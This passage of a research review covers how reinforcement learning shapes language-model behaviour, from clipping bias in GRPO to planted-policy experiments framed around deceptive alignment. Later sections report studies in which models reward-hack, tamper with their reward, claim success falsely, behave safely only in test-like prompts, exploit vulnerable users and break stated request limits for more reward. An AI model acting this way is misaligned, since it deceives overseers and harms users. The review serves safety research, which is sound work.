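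The more common format does not always win. Another model, the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B, initially used code in 92.2% of its responses but was right only 39.9% of the time with it, against 61.5% in ordinary prose. Rewarding correct answers moved the model towards prose, and almost all of its improvement came from the questions on which it switched. Only about 8% of responses were in prose at first, but these were enough for training to reinforce prose for its higher average reward.

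### How clipping favours likely responses

When rewards are random, every policy earns the same on average. The softmax equations therefore predict no drift, because there is no worse option to lose probability. Shao and colleagues trace the drift that does occur to the clipping rule in GRPO.

GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of responses, eight in this study. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model produced the batch. GRPO then maximises

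min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits, here 0.8 and 1.2. The purpose is to stop a single batch from changing the policy too much. Once ρ is above 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token's probability up, but a negative advantage still pushes it down. Below 0.8 the reverse is true.

When rewards are random, positive and negative advantages balance on average, and without clipping the expected update is zero. Clipping removes one side of the balance whenever ρ is outside the limits. If μ is the average contribution of the positive advantages, the expected update follows

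- +μ∇ρ if ρ < 0.8,
- 0 if ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2,
- −μ∇ρ if ρ > 1.2.

The rule pulls tokens back towards their earlier probabilities, but its effect depends on what those probabilities were. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit only at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can push its probability up but never down. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, so even a small increase can trigger clipping. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many updates, this difference lets common tokens gain probability and holds back rare ones.

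Their experiments partly confirm this. With clipping, random rewards increased both code use and accuracy. When they turned clipping off, or changed the batch sizes so that it never took effect, they found no reliable improvement. The runs with changed batch sizes also made only an eighth as many updates, which could by itself explain their stability. The runs with clipping turned off varied greatly with the random seed, and some improved as much as the clipped runs.

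### The dispute over random rewards

In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied that a model should learn nothing from random rewards, and that an algorithm that changes performance under them is not following the true gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms. Performance stayed flat with RLoo, which uses an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and with REBEL, which approximates the natural gradient. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

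Oertell and colleagues also built a problem with two options that were equally good on average, involving no language model or mathematics. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while a basic policy gradient did not. This supports the bias that Shao and colleagues describe, but the two groups disagree about what follows from it. Oertell and colleagues see the unstable results as a reason to distrust claims about reasoning that rest on such algorithms.

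Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accept that clipping makes a model's output more predictable but deny that this explains the gains. They derive an upper limit on the clipping effect and conclude that the effect gives no useful learning signal. In their experiments, greater predictability did not reliably improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models, which Shao and colleagues had mostly not found. The later version of *Spurious Rewards*, for the 2026 ICML conference, nevertheless presents clipping bias as the explanation, whereas the first version left the exact mechanism to future work.

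An algorithm with clipping can make a common format more common even if the reward does not depend on format. This matters more for format shortcuts than the effect on accuracy does. No one has measured how large the effect on format is in ordinary training, where rewards do carry information.

### Which models improve under a wrong reward

One proposed reason for the difference between model families is that Qwen had already seen the test problems (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025). *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for traces of memorisation inside the network, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes much of what it is meant to show, since a model could also improve on those questions by changing how it solves them.

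Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, proposed a broader explanation, which they call model-task alignment. They measure it by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A high value means that the model already produces correct solutions some of the time, so training only has to make them more frequent. Using DAPO, they trained two models with different rewards on mathematics and on logic puzzles:

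| Model and test | Before | True reward | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
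| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

SynLogic contains synthetic puzzles that were very hard for both models at first, and Operation contains puzzles on which both had a high pass@k. To check for memorisation, Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of each test problem and asked it to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2% of MATH-500 problems, and Llama did so for 3.8%. Neither model reproduced any Operation problems, yet both improved on Operation with every kind of reward. Memorisation is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may well contribute to Qwen's results in mathematics.

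Alignment in this sense does not reliably predict the effect of a flawed reward either. Wu and colleagues also count a set of counterfactual puzzles among the well-aligned tasks, but training on incorrect labels lowered Qwen's accuracy on them from 17.2% to 12.8%, and none of the flawed rewards changed Llama's by more than about 3 points. Llama already solved 86.4% of these puzzles, so it had little room to improve. Pass@k also measures only whether a model can reach the right answer, and two models with the same score may use different formats. Shao and colleagues' comparison of code and prose suggests that the format matters too, because strengthening a model's usual format helps only if that format tends to give correct answers.

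## What training does to formats it never rewards

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour even on formats in which nobody scored a single response. Compared with the model's behaviour before training, there are four possible outcomes on such an unrewarded format:

- The improvement transfers, so the model also does better there.
- Nothing changes.
- Performance falls below its earlier level.
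- A different competent behaviour appears, in which the model skilfully does something other than the intended task.

The fourth outcome can produce the same low score as the third, so telling them apart requires reading the responses. Aissi and colleagues used a definition of prompt overfitting that compares layouts after training, so without scores from before training, a gap between two layouts could mean that the untrained one improved less, stayed the same or got worse.

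### How an update reaches another format

Suppose training samples response y to prompt x and finds that it has advantage A. A small step moves the parameters by ηA∇log π(y | x), where η is the learning rate. To first order, this changes the probability of a response y′ to some other prompt x′ by

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ ηA(x, y) ∇log π(y′ | x′) · ∇log π(y | x).

The reward enters only through x and y. The dot product measures how much the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same direction.

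Let y be a correct answer in the trained layout and y′ a correct answer in another. If the dot product is positive, rewarding y makes y′ more likely, so the improvement transfers. If it is close to zero, little changes, and if it is negative, correct answers become rarer in the other layout. Another response to x′ may have a larger dot product than y′ and so gain more. If that response takes skill, the result is the fourth outcome. A real training run consists of many such steps, and the dot products change along the way, so the formula shows why each outcome is possible but does not predict which will occur.

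### Alice and Bob, step by step

The experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues with the names Alice and Bob is a clear example of performance falling. Alice answers after header A and refuses after header B, and Bob does the reverse. To teach both habits, the researchers took 375 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and wrote four responses to each, one for every combination of name and header. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, an abstract that appears to describe the same work, calls the headers "formatting tags".

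The original Gemma model used neither name. After supervised training on the 1,500 examples, the researchers supplied the opening words "I am Alice" or "I am Bob" to check that the model had learned two separate policies. With each name, it answered after the headers that name was trained to answer and refused after the ones that name was trained to refuse.

The researchers then ran GRPO on 480 prompts with header A. Bob refused these questions and earned nothing, so every rewarded response began with Alice's name, which received as much credit as the correct letter. The model therefore learned to respond as Alice, so its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 after header A and fell from 0.40 to 0 after header B. When the researchers trained on header B instead, the model learned to respond as Bob, and its accuracy after header A fell to 0.

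A short calculation reproduces most of this. Suppose the model answers as Alice with probability p after either header, and picks the right letter 65% of the time when it answers. Its accuracy is then 0.65p after header A and 0.65(1 − p) after header B. Training that raises p from 0.5 to 1 therefore raises accuracy after header A from 32.5% to 65% and lowers accuracy after header B from 32.5% to zero.

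By this calculation, accuracy should have started at about 0.33, not 0.40. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the difference to their test, in which the model always chose the most likely next token, so a slight preference for one name became a definite choice. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy after header A rose from 0.30 to 0.60, close to the expected doubling.

### Selection or lost ability

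Both headers carried the same questions, so accuracy fell to zero because the model changed which policy it used, not because it forgot the science. A variant of the experiment gives stronger evidence. Instead of refusing, Alice gives the letter after the correct one, so B becomes C and D becomes A, which requires knowing the answer. After training on header A, accuracy was 65% under that header and had fallen from 40% to 15% under header B. Some correct answers are expected by accident. If the model misjudges 35% of the questions and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong letters, the shift turns a third of them into correct answers, or about 12% of all questions. Under header B, the model was evidently still working out the answers and then applying the wrong rule to them, which is the fourth outcome.

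The published measurements taken after reinforcement learning come from responses that the model wrote from the prompt alone, so they don't show whether training on Alice's responses also weakened the model's behaviour as Bob. The most direct test would be to supply the words "I am Bob" and see whether correct answers return under header B.

### Other models, tasks and languages

Barzdukas and colleagues changed the model, the tasks and the mark that identifies each policy, usually one at a time. In the table, each arrow runs from accuracy before reinforcement learning to accuracy after it:

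| Experiment | Rewarded on | Accuracy there | Accuracy on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Header A | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Header A | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Header A | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Header A | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, shifted letter | Header A | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Gemma 3 4B, no headers | RACE-Middle | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
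| Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning language | Header B | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

The 27-billion-parameter model could answer far more science questions than the smallest model, but it lost its accuracy under header B just as completely.

The experiment without headers used two kinds of task instead. Alice answered ARC-Easy questions and refused questions from RACE-Middle, a set drawn from school reading exams, and Bob did the reverse. No artificial label marked the two sets, though the researchers point out that the model could still tell them apart by content and style. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 34.3% on RACE-Middle when prompted to begin as Bob. Afterwards it scored the same without any prompting, so training seems to have selected Bob without making him better at the task. The score is low for questions with four options, perhaps because the printed prompt template has no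 place for the reading passage.

The last row replaces the names with the language of the model's visible reasoning. The English policy answers after header A and refuses after header B, and the Chinese policy does the reverse. To build the refusals, the researchers kept the reasoning and changed only the final answer. They rewarded only responses to prompts with header B, based on the final answer alone. Reasoning in Chinese rose from 42% to 97% of responses after header B, and from 40% to 95% after header A, which received no reward. The choice of language evidently depended very little on the header, so rewarding Chinese after header B also made it common after header A. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 did not prevent the collapse.

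### Twenty policies over six headers

A larger version used six headers, A to F. Each planted policy answered after three of them and refused after the other three, which gives 20 possible policies. The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate all 20 and to name the active policy in each response. After this stage, no single policy dominated.

They then rewarded correct answers after headers A, D and F. Only the policy ADF answers after all three. Nine others answer after two, nine after one, and BCE after none, so their average rewards are in the ratio 3:2:1:0. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of ADF to nearly 1. Accuracy reached roughly 60% after the three rewarded headers and fell to zero after the other three.

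This mixture contains only one of the eight tied policies in the earlier count for six formats, the one that refuses in every untrained format. The reward alone was therefore enough to select it from the planted policies. If the researchers had rewarded only headers A and D, four of the policies (ABD, ACD, ADE and ADF) would have tied, and their starting probabilities would probably have determined which one training selected.

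A deceptively aligned model is a hypothetical system that behaves well in training to avoid being changed and pursues other goals elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues wanted to know whether training could make such a model better at recognising which tasks belong to training, and so more confident about misbehaving on the rest. The model in their experiment has no hidden goals and reproduces only the outward pattern, in which training on some tasks worsens performance on others.

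### Year labels

Developers can respond to limited coverage with online training, which keeps updating a model on recent tasks from actual use. To test how this could fail, the researchers replaced the headers with year labels from 2024 to 2027. They planted three policies in the supervised data, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the data respectively, and the trained model followed the 2024 cutoff 78% of the time.

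Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 moved the model to the 2025 cutoff, which it then followed 81% of the time. A second round, on questions labelled 2026, moved it to the 2026 cutoff, which it followed 96% of the time. Each round fixed the model's behaviour on questions from the year it covered, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 was zero at every stage.

The policies with cutoffs in 2025 and 2026 tie in the first round, since both answer 2025 questions. The 2025 policy was more common, and it won. It began about three times as likely as the 2026 policy, judging by the supervised data, and ended at least four times as likely, as expected from Proposition 2.1. If the 2026 policy had won, the model would have been ready for 2026 without another round of training.

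### Limits of the planted policies

None of the planted policies answered questions labelled 2027, and in the main experiment neither Alice nor Bob answered after both headers. Supervised training had taught the model to refuse in these cases. Reinforcement learning therefore did not undo a planted refusal or combine two half-useful policies into a generally useful one, but the results do not show that a model without planted refusals would start refusing.

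Barzdukas and colleagues describe their work as small in scale and synthetic. Most runs used one easy set of questions, a visible label for each kind of task and a model that stated its own policy. They relaxed each of these conditions separately but found it hard to relax them all together. Even in the version with reasoning languages, supervised training took several attempts to produce a reliable mixture. They therefore offer the result only as an existence proof.

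### When control carries over to new starting points

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, proved results about transfer in a much simpler setting with no language model. A controller has to bring a system to rest at zero. The system's state x is a list of D numbers, and at each step it changes according to

xₕ₊₁ = Axₕ + Buₕ, with uₕ = Kxₕ,

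where the matrices A and B describe the system and K is the controller that training adjusts. The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states over H steps. Training begins from a few starting states that do not cover every direction. Infinitely many controllers are then perfect in training, and they differ arbitrarily in what they do from other starting states.

The controller begins at K = 0, so it initially does nothing. Razin and colleagues show that each gradient step can change its response only to directions the system has passed through in training. If a starting state is perpendicular to all those directions, the controller still does nothing there, however long training lasts (their Proposition 1). When A and B are both identity matrices, the system never leaves the directions it started in, so nothing transfers.

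Their second example is a system that, left alone, moves from direction 1 to direction 2, then to 3 and so on, before returning to 1. Training always starts in direction 1. Because the controller does nothing at first, the system drifts through every other direction, and the gradient adjusts the response to each. With a suitable step size, a single update already gives a perfect training score. Working through their solution, the controller leaves a fraction

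2(d − 1)/(H + D)

of the uncontrolled movement when the system starts in direction d. With five directions and five steps, the fractions for the four unseen directions are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. With 45 steps they are 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%. Transfer becomes perfect as the number of steps grows without limit.

A preference for small weights would have led to a worse result, because the controller with the smallest weights, among those that are perfect in training, ignores the unseen directions entirely. In linear regression, gradient descent is known to find the smallest solution that fits the data, but policy gradient does not do so in this system. The example is a reason not to assume that every kind of simplicity known from supervised learning carries over to reinforcement learning.

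For systems with a random matrix A, the guarantee is extremely weak because it covers only the first update and requires a tiny step size. With five directions and two time steps, the largest permitted step size guarantees an average improvement of about one part in 10,000. Full training did far better in experiments. In random systems with five directions and five time steps, the controller generalised substantially but imperfectly to unseen starting states, and often less well than in the rotating system.

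Razin and colleagues also trained small neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum and to steer a four-rotor drone. An untrained controller lets both fall, so training includes states below the starting point. The trained networks worked almost perfectly from starting points lower than those used in training.

This system is only loosely comparable to a language model. In single-turn training, a response does not affect the next prompt, so a model cannot move itself from one prompt layout to another. An agent that uses tools might do so, for instance by triggering an error message in an unusual layout, and the final reward would then also depend on how it handled that layout. Different text layouts also share words and grammar, so they are unlikely to be as separate inside a model as perpendicular directions are in this system.

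### Similar goals gain and dissimilar ones can lose

Brown and Young's maze agents give a rough measurement of how training on one goal affects others. Each agent chose between two coloured shapes in 276 different pairings. The training reward did not depend on these choices, yet the agents had coherent preferences. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for a given agent, the scores predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7% of held-out pairings, excluding near ties.

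To predict such preferences, Brown and Young describe each object by a vector φ that marks its colour and shape. The agent's value for the object is φ · Sw. Training changes the ten numbers in w, while the matrix S is the same for all agents and captures how readily they learn each feature and confuse it with others. If all values start at zero, training on a goal φ gives another object φ′ a share

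(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

of the value that the goal itself acquires. This has the same form as the dot product in the general formula for an update, with a handful of features in place of millions of parameters.

The matrix that they fitted to their agents gives the following shares after training on a red cross:

| Object | Share of the trained object's value |
|---|---|
| Red cross (trained) | 1.00 |
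| Blue cross | 0.63 |
| Red ring | 0.25 |
| Blue ring | −0.13 |

Most of the value that a red cross gains in training carries over to a cross of another colour, but much less carries over to a red object of another shape. A blue ring, which has neither feature, becomes slightly less attractive than it was before training.

Further training changes w only in the direction Sᵀφ of the new goal, and only until that goal is valuable enough. What earlier training left in the other directions remains. Consistent with this, the agents kept preferences for features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked those features. An unrewarded format may similarly bring out habits from an earlier stage of training that the latest stage did not change.

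With 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in 79.0% of clear cases. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model used only the most recent goal, but only to 78.6% when it used both goals without their order. Brown and Young trained all the agents with one kind of network in one kind of maze, and used a single random seed for each. Nobody has fitted such a matrix to the formats used with language models.

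### Transfer in language models

In language models without planted policies, gains often reach tasks that earned no reward, though unevenly. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training on chat prompts with a learned reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with an answer checker. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model and grew as the training prompts became more open-ended, while performance with a checker levelled off whatever the prompts were.

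Some apparent transfer is a change in where the model writes its answer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. On one question, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the letter B in a box. A scoring program that reads only boxes marks the first answer wrong and the second right. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, scoring only boxed answers gave a gain of 30.6 points, while accepting any clearly stated answer, boxed or not, gave a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs.

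Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points when measured with scoring programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points with Lyu's program, so 82% of the gain measured with the copied programs came from the answer format. The share was 77% when language models read the responses in place of Lyu's program, and 79% even when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. These figures include only comparisons where the copied programs showed a clear gain. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%. The figures are based on outputs that Lyu generated with new prompts, not on the scores that the models' developers published.

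The habit of boxing answers transferred most. Among outputs with a readable answer, the share containing a box rose from 26.6% to 58.3% on these unrewarded kinds of question. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, however, the original model already boxed answers when asked, the trained model rarely did so unless asked, and almost none of the reported gain came from format. This pair differs from the others in both size and training, so the comparison does not show which one made the habit depend on the prompt.

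## Evidence from safety training and realistic agent tasks

Developers use safety training to teach models habits such as honesty and refusing dangerous requests, and want those habits to hold in every format. Current safety training concentrates on short interactions, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes, but many models now also work as agents. An agent runs inside a scaffold, software that lets the model call tools, read the results and keep acting over many steps. A model that had learned to behave safely only in chat would still earn full reward in chat-style safety training.

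### Aligned in chat, misaligned as an agent

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a gap of this kind at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where the model could pass the tests without solving the problem. The model learned about such hacks either from its prompt or from invented documents that described them. After reinforcement learning rewarded the hacks, the model also began to misbehave on unrelated evaluations. This emergent misalignment came from rewarded cheating instead of supervised training on examples of insecure code.

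The researchers then applied standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the summary in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, the model behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues count this as conditional misalignment, like the cases they produced with supervised training. Several remedies worked. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) lists more diverse safety training among them. This does not show what caused the gap between chat and agentic behaviour, because adding agent-style prompts would introduce new layouts, kinds of decision and temptations all at once.

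Eshuijs and colleagues also point out that the study used a closed model and reported few details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt the reward-hacking stage with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They report that when the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. When the models knew of the hacks only from invented documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did. The GPT-OSS models may have tried the hacks too rarely for training to reinforce them.

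Misalignment after the hacking was uneven. The next table gives the share of misaligned responses in the four runs that learned to hack from documents alone:

| Run | General questions | Alignment questions | "Monitor Disruption" | "Frame Colleague" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
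| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

These models had no safety training after the hacking, yet they misbehaved far less on general questions than on "Frame Colleague". Part of a gap between kinds of test can therefore exist before any chat-style safety training begins. Hacking may not account for all of the 65%, since the 7-billion-parameter model also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers ran the same training with the hacks disabled.

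If a model misbehaves more in one format than another before safety training, the gap can remain even when the training works equally well in both. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 5% of chat tests and 50% of agentic tasks, and that safety training divides the odds of misbehaviour by 50 in both. The rates fall to about 0.1% and 2%. A few hundred chat tests would probably reveal no failures, while the same number of agentic tests would reveal several.

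### Explanations that compete with a format shortcut

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* separates two assumptions behind current safety training: that good behaviour carries over when a model works inside a scaffold, and that it carries over to new real-world situations. A format shortcut would mainly violate the first. The paper cites evidence that this assumption can fail. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in plain chat often carry out the same requests when they act as agents, even without a jailbreak, and a difference in topic can't explain this. The Python-string template that Dubiński and colleagues used had a similar effect on identical questions, though that model had learned from supervised examples.

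Subject matter can be just as effective a cue as format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that all had the same form. Of these, 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary general questions. When the researchers gave the questions a maritime setting without changing their layout, the model gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for ways to make quick money in the maritime industry and 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip.

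*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found a similar dependence on subject. Fine-tuning four models on well-behaved examples from one domain, such as privacy, made them more misaligned on tests in the same domain, but mostly not in others. The main exception was privacy in the Llama models. For example, Llama-3.2-3B was misaligned on 31.2% of privacy tests after training on privacy, and on 13% after training on the safety domain instead. A safety test about other subjects could easily miss such an effect.

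Safe behaviour may also be harder to transfer to new tasks than ordinary skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. In its experiments, controllers, a simulated quadcopter and a Llama 3.2 agent for customer-management software learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. If this holds for safety training in general, changing the layout of chat prompts would leave much of the gap in place.

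An agentic task also gives the model a score to win. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, describes a model the size of Claude Opus trained on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulated evaluations, the model attacked computer systems without authorisation and tampered with its reward. The study found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or reward-seeking beyond the current episode, and describes the model as willing to misbehave in pursuit of reward on the task at hand. Such a model could behave well in an ordinary chat, whatever the layout, because there is no score to win.

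Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to fail. If a model has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 39% chance of taking at least one harmful action in 50 steps.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety in agentic tasks and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains remained. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites this work in support of its hypothesis that safety learned in chat does not fully transfer to agents. The experiment did show that agents responded differently than expected from earlier chat research, but it did not measure how much safety training carries over from chat.

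Anthropic's comparison of chat and agentic tests is good evidence that chat-style safety training can leave a model misaligned in agentic tasks. It is weak evidence that the layout itself was the cue, because the tests also differed in subject, length and incentives.

### Safe behaviour only in test-like prompts

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning in four environments with loopholes, without telling them to exploit anything. In the environment closest to a format shortcut, models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains that the harmful and harmless prompts were written in different styles, and the models relied on style instead of learning what made a request harmful. For example, an auditor might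 write formally, while ordinary users write casually and make typing mistakes.

How closely this resembles the tied policies in earlier sections depends on what training rewarded for casual requests. If every casual request in training was harmless, a policy that responds to style and one that responds to danger earned the same reward. If training also included harmful casual requests and rewarded compliance with them, the policy that responds to style earned more, so the scoring would have caused the problem, as in reward hacking.

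The other three environments are clearer examples of reward hacking. In one, models graded their own answers and were only occasionally audited, and they learned to claim success whether or not they had succeeded. In another, models were rewarded for summaries that shared words with a reference text, and they copied text to raise the score. In the last, models had access to a field that held the score, and they learned to alter it.

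IBM Research describes two routes to these habits. In the self-grading and writing-style environments, models found the exploit by chance, and training then amplified it. With the word-overlap score, the exploit earned reward from the start. The first route fits what the softmax equations predict for a rare but rewarded behaviour.

The exploits spread beyond the environments where the models had learned them, though the abstract of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* says they did so "in structured but limited ways". IBM Research calls them general skills that apply broadly to new tasks, which may overstate the effect. Exploits also passed from a capable model to others that learned from its outputs. In several cases, they were more persistent when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from another model. Scores on the intended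 task sometimes stayed level or improved as models picked up exploits, so ordinary performance figures would not have revealed the change.

Eshuijs and colleagues object that most of these environments do not involve the kind of harm that safety training teaches a model to avoid. A model can copy text into a summary without overcoming a habit of refusing, so the results provide little evidence about how well such a habit withstands reinforcement learning.

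### When safe and harmful answers can both score well

To test that resistance, Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO in three simulated conversations. In "Therapy Talk" the model acts as a therapist to users with ongoing problems such as substance abuse. In "Action Advice" a general chatbot answers people who are considering something harmful for the first time, and in the third it discusses politics. Another language model played the user and scored how satisfied that user would be.

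Half the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement or political flattery could satisfy them and so earn reward. A response could also gain reward without being harmful, through its tone or by asking the user questions, and the larger models in Therapy Talk earned high rewards with much less harmful advice. The safe and harmful policies therefore earned nearly equal reward, but within each model family, the model with the highest reward also gave the most harmful advice.

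The main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than others. Larger models tended to have a smaller gap in Therapy Talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the largest gap during training, but a larger gap in Action Advice (+0.81) and the political environment (+0.72).

The researchers traced this reversal by changing Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation with size. Adding an explicit description of vulnerable users shifted the result slightly towards Therapy Talk, but with high variance. The correlations came close to those of Therapy Talk only after they also removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users.

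In the original Action Advice, a validation-seeking style distinguished gameable users from cautious ones. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs of danger and are also better at detecting subtle signs that exploitation will be rewarded. This supports the earlier point that a cue's extractability depends on the model.

Safety training mattered more than size alone. Two 7-billion-parameter base models without instruction and safety training exploited gameable users in Therapy Talk about as much as the smallest chat models did. The researchers attribute the difference to how often a model gives harmful advice at the start of RL. A safety-trained model rarely does, so GRPO has little harmful advice to reinforce.

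Their attempts to measure this starting point were less successful. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models all began with no gap in Therapy Talk, but the 4-billion model ended with more exploitation than the two smaller ones. Sampling 100 responses per environment from each untrained model did not predict the later results either. That sample is too small to distinguish rare habits, since a response with a probability of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of not appearing in it. Training drew about 1,500 responses to gameable users, which would include one or two examples on average at that rate, but almost certainly none at a rate of one in a million. But the models' token probabilities for harmful responses did not follow the reversal between environments either, so rare sampling is at best part of the explanation.

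The experiment used relatively small models and simulated users. Three human raters agreed well with the language model that judged harmfulness, but a second language model had low agreement with the satisfaction scores used as rewards.

### When the shortcut earns more

In other tasks the intended rule loses on reward alone. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built more than 800 task instances in which an agent can meet its basic goal within the stated rules but can earn more by breaking them. If V(τ) is the task reward for a sequence of actions τ, each such conflict task satisfies

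max V(τ) over permitted τ < max V(τ) over forbidden τ.

In one group of tasks, the agent completes jobs by sending requests to an external service, and it is allowed only a limited number of requests. The software does not enforce this limit, and requests beyond it can get more real work done. The reward measures that work correctly but ignores whether the requests were allowed. Each task also has a second version with a higher limit, in which the same actions earn the same reward without breaking a rule.

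Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, either on task reward alone or with 1 point subtracted for any violation. A "profitable" violation is one that scores higher than every permitted solution. On tasks with the smaller allowance, the results were:

| Model | Profitable violations | Completed without any violation | Work done (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5% | 72.9% | 0.675 |
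| Task reward only | 70.8% | 25.0% | 0.908 |
| Task reward with penalty | 0% | 91.7% | 0.689 |

The instructions always stated the allowance, so missing information does not explain the violations. A permitted solution becomes optimal again when the penalty is larger than the extra reward from the best forbidden solution. The penalty in the experiment removed the profitable violations. In 93.8% of attempts with the larger allowance, the agent still used more than the smaller allowance would have permitted, without breaking a rule.

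Shen also mixed conflict tasks with ordinary ones. After the same amount of training, a mixture with 25% conflict tasks led to profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts on the request tasks, compared with 81.3% for training on conflict tasks alone. The smaller share only delayed the outcome, as the rate for the 25% mixture reached 97.9% (47 of 48 attempts) after 128 updates. On separate tasks about allocating resources over time, it reached 83.3%.

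The ordinary tasks in the mixture allowed and rewarded heavy use, so a policy could earn the same reward on them whether it respected the limit or ignored it. The conflict tasks were a minority of the mixture, but they gave the policy that ignored the limit an advantage because they rewarded the violation. In the earlier example with dangerous requests in tool layouts, a small share of additional examples had the opposite effect and favoured the intended rule.

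The violations carried over to new tasks. On 12 of 24 new request tasks, the original model had never broken a rule. The trained model broke a rule in 21 of 24 attempts on those 12 tasks, and 19 of the violations were profitable. Training also changed behaviour in workflows with different rules, where the agent had to renew its evidence and approvals before publishing a result. The original model completed 43 of 64 attempts at these workflows without a violation. Training on task reward reduced this to 34, and training with the penalty raised it to 57.

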